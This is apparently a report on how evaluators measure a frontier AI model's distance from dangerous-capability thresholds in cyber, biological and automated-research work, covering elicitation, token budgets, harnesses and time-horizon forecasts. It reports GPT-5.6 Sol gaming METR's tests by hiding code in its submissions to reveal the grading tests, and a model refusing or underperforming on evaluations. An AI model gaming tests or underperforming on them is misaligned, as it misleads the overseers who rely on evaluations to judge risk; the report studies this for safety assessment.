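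Nobody knew how the gains combine. If they multiplied, five enhancements each worth a factor of 5 would together be worth a factor of over 3,000. Davidson and colleagues suspected the true figure was much lower, and some of the results they collected support this. When researchers added voting to fine-tuning on cleaned papers, the estimated gain rose from a factor of 5 to 12 on one test but only from 5 to 6 on another. In another project, six successive changes raised a programming model's score from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of them slightly lowered the score when added.

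The measure also fails for tasks that a bare model can't attempt. A model that can only produce text can't operate a computer network, however much compute goes into its training, so there is no C′ to compare with. Agent software makes such tasks possible, and several dangerous capabilities depend on them. The estimates are therefore least informative about agent software, which is the most important enhancement for cyberattacks.

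### Letting a model work for longer

A user can also improve a model's results just by giving it more time. Evaluators measure this time in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and usually stop a test when the model has used a fixed number of them.

For a long time this limit made little difference. Older agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly led to more failure. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this changed with models released from about November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular found that on cyber tasks, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

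The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Almost anyone can afford such prices, but further gains eventually become expensive because performance grows with the logarithm of spending. Each gain of the same size costs about twice as much as the one before. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error. The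 lowest point estimates what an attacker would have to pay, which is a closer measure of a model's distance from a threshold than its success rate.

Time limits distort the results most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, found that agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a task lasting weeks. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, and many short runs could not have replaced the long one.

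AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, without changing the model, increased this length from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model. At the current frontier, it increased from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

The pattern is more mixed in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the largest that evaluators commonly use. The last column divides that gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

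| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
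| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as quickly per doubling of the budget as scores on FrontierMath. The total gain on TerminalBench looks negligible because its budget grew by less than half. The medical test is the clearest case of a plateau, since more than 600 times the usual budget produced almost no gain. The mathematics result is the least precise, because it rests on only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

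The scoring method probably makes the gains look larger than those an ordinary user would see. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

How quickly and clearly an attacker learns whether something worked depends on the type of harm. A program can test at once whether an attack on a simulated network has worked, while a laboratory experiment may take days and then fail for unclear reasons. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, and less when feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. If so, a larger token budget should add more danger in cybersecurity than in biology, but AISI's evidence so far comes mainly from tasks with quick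 feedback.

### One model with two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model the questions, sends the model's actions back to the test and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. Changing the harness can affect test results more than a large amount of extra reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results published on the same day in September 2026. Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in the other harness, the Provider Adapter.

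The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. OpenAI designed its models to work with these features.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at the same settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
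|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. A large elicitation gap can therefore be closed at no extra cost.

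OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores puzzled the company. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves as the record of the game grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

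ARC Prize keeps the standard harness simple so that it can compare models from different companies under the same conditions. To estimate how close one model is to a threshold, an evaluator instead needs the best set-up anyone is likely to use. A score from the standard harness can therefore understate how close a model is, while comparing scores from different set-ups can exaggerate the gap between models. Some press reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, which greatly exaggerated the difference between the two.

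People outside the developer may be able to make similar improvements. Strands Agents, which offers open-source agent software, reported that with its software, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same set of games. Skill at puzzle games isn't a dangerous capability, so the size of these gains doesn't carry over directly to weapons or cyberattacks.

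### Do developers now find nearly everything?

Developers have learned a lot about elicitation since 2023, so there may be little left for anyone else to find. Many of the early enhancements are now part of the models. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they answer or use a tool, so an attacker would gain little by telling them to think step by step. For the same reason, Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might rely less on special agent software, though they were very uncertain about this.

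Evaluators can also have advantages over attackers. They may be able to test versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests, or fine-tune a model for the ability in question, neither of which an ordinary customer can do. Evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, though perhaps not more than a well-funded state. Their advantage largely disappears if the model's weights become public.

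The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this optimistic view, because the low scores came from an outside test and the developer knew how to get much better ones. But a regulator relying on that test would have badly underestimated what ordinary users could already do. OpenAI also wrote that at least once before, it had been surprised by a low public score and traced the cause to a harness that discarded reasoning.

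A stronger reason for doubt is that better models often benefit from enhancements that did little for their predecessors. Project Zero's tools helped GPT-4 Turbo enormously but hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern with step-by-step thinking, which helped larger models more. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reliably solved a larger share of tasks on all six tests for which they could compare generations, often with the biggest gains on the hardest tasks. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

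A test set-up that reveals nearly all of one model's abilities may miss much of what its successor can do, and someone may invent a new enhancement technique after testing ends. Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should test with the best enhancements available and consider introducing protections before a model reaches the dangerous level. They also said that a developer may need a smaller safety margin if it keeps control of the model, because it can monitor how customers use it and block risky enhancements.

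How much a tested model can still improve also depends on the subject. On medical questions, all six models stopped improving within the usual token budget, so an attacker would probably gain little by letting them work longer, though a new tool might still help. But on AISI's set of 71 short cyber challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The scores at those limits are therefore lower bounds, even though the budgets were far larger than evaluators normally allow.

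## How do evaluators measure how far a model is below a threshold?

Evaluators combine several kinds of test, which vary in how much time and money they take and how closely they resemble the dangerous task. Developers can run an automated quiz on every new model, while an experiment with human participants may take weeks and cover only one version. None of these tests directly measures a model's distance from the threshold, so evaluators also have to judge how far short it falls.

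### From quizzes to experiments with people

The cheapest test is a set of questions that a computer can grade. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and found that these question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

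These question sets vary in how closely they resemble laboratory work. Questions in one common set, WMDP, are often like those in a science quiz. Another, ProtocolQA, tests whether models can find errors inserted into published protocols, though a real attacker could look up the correct version. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative, because its questions are about fixing practical laboratory problems and its designers tried to choose ones with no answer online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions from their own specialties.

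Proxy tasks ask a model to do a longer piece of work that resembles part of the dangerous task. They are most useful when they range from easy to hard and evaluators know how well people do on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released to vetted users in September, describes a proxy task that involves modelling and designing RNA sequences. The company Dyno Therapeutics had given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Evaluators can rank a model's score among theirs, which gives more information than a pass or fail.

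Evaluators can also learn more from a task by giving credit for each step a model completes. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes a Carnegie Mellon University test that scores attacks on a browser component in five tiers, the highest for gaining the ability to run any command on the target system. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it on two. Their average scores were closer, at 9.90 points out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 completed parts of attacks that it couldn't finish. The comparison is rough because Mythos Preview received occasional hints from people.

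In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers, work through a harmful scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. They can notice strengths and weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for, but their ratings are subjective and few people have the right expertise.

Controlled uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without the model, come closest to measuring what many thresholds describe. But they are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how well participants use the model.

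| Type of test | What a good result shows | What a poor result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model can answer relevant questions | Whether a search tool would supply the missing facts |
| Proxy task | The model can do a similar piece of work | Whether better tools or more time would be enough |
| Partial credit | How far the model gets before it fails | How hard the remaining steps are |
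| Expert red-teaming | Specialists found the model useful in a realistic scenario | Whether other specialists would get more from it |
| Uplift trial | People do better with the model than without it | Whether the trial was too small, or people used the model badly |

### What a pass and a fail prove

In a rule-out test, evaluators take a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability.

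Passing a test is strong evidence that the model can do the test task, unless it had seen the answers. Passing is weaker evidence of danger, because the real activity may also require physical skill, equipment or materials.

A failure proves less than a pass, because a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Epoch AI nonetheless considers low scores on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk, and high scores highly ambiguous. This is reasonable if the evaluators have tried hard to get the model to succeed. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass their test 70% of the time, because the set-up sometimes prevents it from showing the ability, and a model without it would pass 40% of the time, because the test is easier than the real activity. A failure would then lower their estimate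 from 20% to about 11%, while a pass would raise it to about 30%.

If better elicitation meant that a model with the ability passed 95% of the time, a failure would lower the chance that the tested model has the ability to about 2%, and a pass would raise it to about 37%. Better elicitation therefore makes a failure much more reassuring but has less effect on how to interpret a pass.

When a failed test understates a model's ability, a common reason is that the model refused the task. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse in red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests for CB-1, so several of its reported scores come from an earlier version without safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

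A poor grading method can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to design DNA that would get past the screening used by gene synthesis companies. The automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that wouldn't produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to stop using this test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would be biologically viable.

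### How much do repeated failures prove?

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and evaluators run it n times independently. The chance that every run fails is (1 − p)^n. We can find the highest success rate that remains plausible after n failures by setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true success rate were higher, the evaluators would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

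| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that fails ten out of ten attempts could still have a success rate of about 26%. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

To show that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators need to see about 3,000 failures in a row. This would cost $30,000 at $10 a run, the average AISI reported for its larger budget on cyber tasks. Evaluators can't directly establish success rates this low for human users, because a laboratory trial with 3,000 participants would be about 20 times the size of the one Hong and colleagues ran.

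The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, so it doesn't account for the elicitation gap. Ten failures on one task are weak evidence about other tasks, and we couldn't use even 3,000 failures without a debugger to estimate how often the model would succeed with one.

### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 covers biological tests of most of these kinds, including an uplift trial on acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes such trials. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. One group could use basic internet resources, while another also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

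Participants who used Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. This is evidence that the model helped non-experts plan, but it is less clear how close Opus 4 was to a dangerous level.

Anthropic measured uplift as a multiple of the internet group's score, which was 25%, and set the bar for "significant additional risk" at five times that score. As Epoch AI pointed out, this would require a score of 125%. If scores couldn't exceed 100%, even a model that helped everyone write a perfect plan would have shown only fourfold uplift. Anthropic's model card didn't give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether any model could reach the bar. Anthropic hadn't published the rubric either, so readers couldn't tell what a score of 25% meant.

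Whether a model reaches a threshold expressed as a multiple also depends heavily on how well people do without the model. If AI access raises scores from 10% to 50%, the uplift is fivefold. If it raises them from 40% to 80%, the gain is still 40 points but the uplift is only twofold. A model will therefore seem further below the threshold on tasks that are easier without AI.

Easy tasks can hide uplift, because a model has little room to improve on a comparison group that already succeeds. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no evidence that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took the result as a sign that hands-on knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people had suggested, though it acknowledged that the study was very small and the protocols fairly basic.

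The Opus 4 trial also tested only written plans. Epoch AI noted that trials like this miss the physical skills people learn by doing, and largely miss the difficulty of getting access to a suitable laboratory. Laboratory trials can capture more of this, but they may overstate the danger by giving participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it by ending before a determined attacker would give up.

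Epoch AI concluded that developers' evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The evaluations could not rule this out either, so Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its protections for Opus 4.

### Is Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2?

By September 2026, Anthropic's automated tests of how much a model can help with known biological weapons were no longer reassuring. The table shows Mythos 5.1's results and the levels Anthropic considers notable.

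| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| VCT | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| DNA screening test | 1 of 10 viruses | All 10 viruses |

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2, the ability to substitute for scarce specialists. That judgement relies heavily on people's assessments of the model.

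Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

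Three people who disagree this much can't show very precisely how far a model is below the threshold. If we treat them as a random sample of chemistry experts, their results are compatible with up to 63% of such experts giving a 4, even though none of the three did. Outside reviewers of the published evidence noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts in all. If nine experts had taken part and none had given a 4, the upper bound would still be 28%.

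The experts' descriptions of what the model lacked are more useful than their ratings. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It made optimistic plans and told users that real obstacles wouldn't be a problem, but readily changed the plans when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to question the model tended to catch these errors, while others kept them in their work.

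This suggests that the model is less useful to a novice than its test scores imply. But CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which may already include biologists who can catch many of the mistakes. One of Anthropic's exercises suggests that this expertise matters. It paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

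The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

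That finding is some evidence against the conclusion that the model can't replace specialists, but the exercise was far too small to settle the question. Only two of the five teams were specialists, so even if they had finished first and second, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. The teams also wrote plans for a defensive problem, whereas CB-2 covers the whole process from design to use.

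Automated tests avoid some of this subjectivity, but the comparison with people has to be fair. In the RNA task, human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. Outside reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The difference is even larger at the prices they quoted. Two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times the $50 cost of a million tokens, excluding the processor.

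If more computing time would raise the model's score, as it does on many cyber tasks, the RNA result understates how close the model is to human experts. The reviewers recommended giving the model more time or publishing how its score changes with computing time.

They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. They were more troubled by the lack of outside checking. Anthropic had let third parties test a nearly final version for some other risks, including those from autonomous models, but it disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The public evidence therefore reasonably supports the claim that the model is below CB-2, but gives little indication of how far below.

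How far a model is below the threshold also depends on which version of CB-2 we use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but maintains that they do not meet the new definition. The same abilities might look closer to the April definition, which required only significant help, though it also required far greater damage.

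### CoBench and automated research

For automated AI research, Anthropic can compare models directly with its own staff. Its CoBench test uses technical problems that staff have already solved and measures how often a model can identify the underlying cause. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the following figures from the August report.

| Model or level | CoBench score |
|---|---|
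| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2, for use only inside Anthropic | 62.8% |
| Level thought to represent full substitution for research staff | 85% |

Model 2 scored 62.8%, about 22 points below the 85% level, but that gap is hard to interpret. Anthropic removed problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the scores cover only the harder ones. If the removed problems made up half of the original set and Model 2 could solve them all, it would score about 81% on the full set. How far Model 2 is from the 85% level therefore depends on whether Anthropic set that level for the harder problems or for the full range of research work.

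Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, even though removing the problems Mythos Preview could solve should have lowered Mythos Preview's score. This could be a real weakness in Mythos 5 or just chance. If the test had 200 problems, chance could easily explain their 4.5-point difference, but it would be a less likely explanation for the 12.5-point difference between Mythos 5 and Model 2.

Model 2's lead looks much smaller on Anthropic's general capability index, where it is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. He suspects this gap understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic may have trained it mainly for internal work. A general index can also miss an improvement in the particular skill that a threshold covers.

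Even a score above 85% wouldn't show that a model could replace a research team. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, and senior researchers also decide which problems are worth studying. CoBench is therefore more useful for showing that a model can't yet do the work than for showing that it can.

Evaluators can count the problems a model solves, but Anthropic has relied partly on what its employees believed. The section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, cited a staff survey to support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR reviewed the section and thought the survey provided little evidence, because it had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

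METR objected to the report's data and also to its argument, which overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

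METR also had access to non-public information, which allowed a more thorough check than readers of the public report could make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence carried over from an earlier review, such as a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August edition.

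Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for automated research. The company had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and it did not think the model was close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. METR's testing of the model was consistent with that assessment.

### When tests stop showing distance

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that better models can't score noticeably higher. Suppose a test has 100 questions, five of which have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that makes a mistake on one valid question in 50 would score about 93, while one that makes a mistake on one in 500 would score about 95. The scores differ by only about two points, but if the models made mistakes at the same rates on each step of a longer task, the first would have an even chance of completing 34 steps without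 a mistake and the second 346.

This has already caused confusion in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to saturated, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. The gap became clear only with newer, harder tests. The Next Web reports a similar problem in Anthropic's August risk report, where its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements.

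A high score on a saturated test doesn't establish that a model has crossed a threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets. The score therefore can't show how well the model would manipulate real people.

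Some tests stop being useful for ruling out a capability long before models saturate them. A score of 58% on VCT is well below the maximum, but it is more than twice the experts' average. Evaluators can still use the test to compare models, though small differences mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of VCT, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order.

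Once automated tests can no longer show how far a model is below a threshold, evaluators have to develop harder ones or rely more on expert judgement. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found no sign that Anthropic had introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since late May. They warned that expert panels may become impractical as models improve faster and developers have less time to test them.

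### What should an evaluator report?

Besides the score, a useful report would give the range of performance someone could reach with a stated budget. It would also list the abilities the model still lacks and estimate the minimum resources needed to supply each one.

For example, suppose evaluators have 40 cyber tasks and believe that a model able to complete 30 of them would be dangerous. The model completes 18 in the standard test and 22 with a larger token budget. The evaluators then read the records of the 18 tasks it still can't do:

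- On ten tasks, the model fails because it lacks one particular tool, which an engineer could build in two weeks for about $5,000.
- On the other eight, it misunderstands the problem, and neither hints nor extra time help.

The standard score suggests that the model is 12 tasks short of the danger level. But with $5,000 and two weeks of work, someone could build a tool that lets the model complete anywhere from 22 to 32 tasks, depending on how well the tool works. The danger level is inside that range, so the next step should be to build the tool and repeat the test.

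Evaluators could describe the gaps in Mythos 5.1 in a similar way. The model corrected its plans when people challenged them, so better checking might fix some of its overconfidence without new training. It lacked new ideas however people prompted it, which suggests this gap would be harder to close. Evaluators would need to test both possibilities, because the experts' median rating of 2 doesn't establish either.

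Some of these details could help an attacker, which is a good reason to give the full account only to trusted reviewers. Epoch AI accepts that developers have to withhold some information about biological tests, but points out that they also leave out details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores, the kinds of elicitation they used and who did the red-teaming.

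## How soon will the next model cross the threshold?

A developer whose model is below a threshold also needs to know how soon a successor will cross it. If a measure of ability grows at a steady rate, the developer can calculate how many months remain before the crossing and compare that with the time needed to build protections. METR and AISI track growth with a measure called the time horizon.

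### Turning a gap in ability into months

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours.

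If a model's horizon is H, the threshold is at H*, and horizons double every d months, the time left is:

d × log₂(H* / H)

Suppose a developer decides that a model able to complete 32-hour tasks half the time would be dangerous, and its current model has a horizon of 8 hours. The horizon has to double twice, to 16 hours and then to 32. The table shows how long that takes at three growth rates estimated from METR's data, and what happens if the developer starts work today on protections that take nine months to build.

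| Doubling time | Time until the threshold | Nine-month protections |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6 months | 3 months late |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1 month late |
| 7 months | 14 months | 5 months early |

The nine-month figure is hypothetical, but delays of this length matter in practice. OpenAI's models went from its High level to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months, so a nine-month project that began when they reached High would have finished about two months after they reached Critical.

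A developer may have less time than the table suggests. METR's trend is based on release dates, but a developer has a new model in-house before its release. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation.

### How stable are the inputs?

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. AISI fitted METR's data for models from late 2024 onwards, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. A shorter period is more relevant if progress has sped up, but it contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the result.

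Changing METR's tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024, from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made growth look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The developer also has to know where its model is now. In the January results, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. At one doubling every four months, a model with that horizon would be about 10 months from a 32-hour threshold. It would be 14 months away at the low end of the interval and less than 6 months away at the high end.

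Errors in the human task times add to this uncertainty. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the task lengths could reduce the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. At the four-month rate, a true horizon 30% lower would give the developer about two more months, and one 60% lower would give more than five.

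The choice of reliability level matters even more. In METR's earlier data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 80 to 120 minutes. If the danger began when a model could complete 32-hour tasks 80% of the time, this model would be at least four doublings away instead of two. At one doubling every four months, that would take 16 to 18 months.

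A horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to the ability a threshold covers. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about two years of progress. A developer that used a software horizon to estimate its distance from a biological threshold could be wrong by a similar amount.

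Even within software, a horizon describes an average over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore learn to do a particular dangerous task well before or well after its horizon reached the length of that task.

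### When the tests run out

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the example above, METR could follow the model's progress to 16 hours, one doubling below the threshold, but could not reliably confirm that a successor had reached 32. The developer would therefore lack reliable measurements when it most needs to know how much time is left.

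A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its estimated horizon depended mainly on how the researchers treated cheating. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

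| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Compared with a 32-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 1.5 doublings below |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | About 1 doubling above |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | More than 3 doublings above |

The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 40 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and 13 to 11,400 hours when it discarded them. The second interval is much wider because discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

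METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable use of the remaining evidence, but evaluators can't use the trend to detect a model that has departed from it. How evaluators should treat cheating may also depend on which capability the threshold covers. An answer stolen from the grader shows little about whether a model could have done a software engineering task, while getting around a test environment's restrictions may itself be evidence of cybersecurity ability.

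AISI had a similar problem with its cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which reduced the time for two doublings from 16 months to just over 9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that test used only past models, so it could not show whether the next ones would follow the same trend.

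AISI can't yet tell whether those two models are exceptions or part of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI warns that its evidence does not establish when AI will reach any particular threshold.

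### Predicting an ability before it appears

Time horizons are useful only when models can already do some of the tasks, because if every model scores no better than chance, there is no growth to extrapolate. Finer scoring sometimes reveals gradual progress, but Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that performance on two common tests still rose abruptly even when measured by the probability models gave to the right answer.

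Their alternative was to fine-tune small models on the task. This makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear earlier still. To predict when a model will gain the ability without fine-tuning, they did the following:

1. They took saved versions of a small model from different stages of training and measured each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which falls as training continues.
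2. They fine-tuned these versions on different amounts of data and tested them on the task.
3. For each amount of data, they estimated the loss at which performance began to rise above chance.
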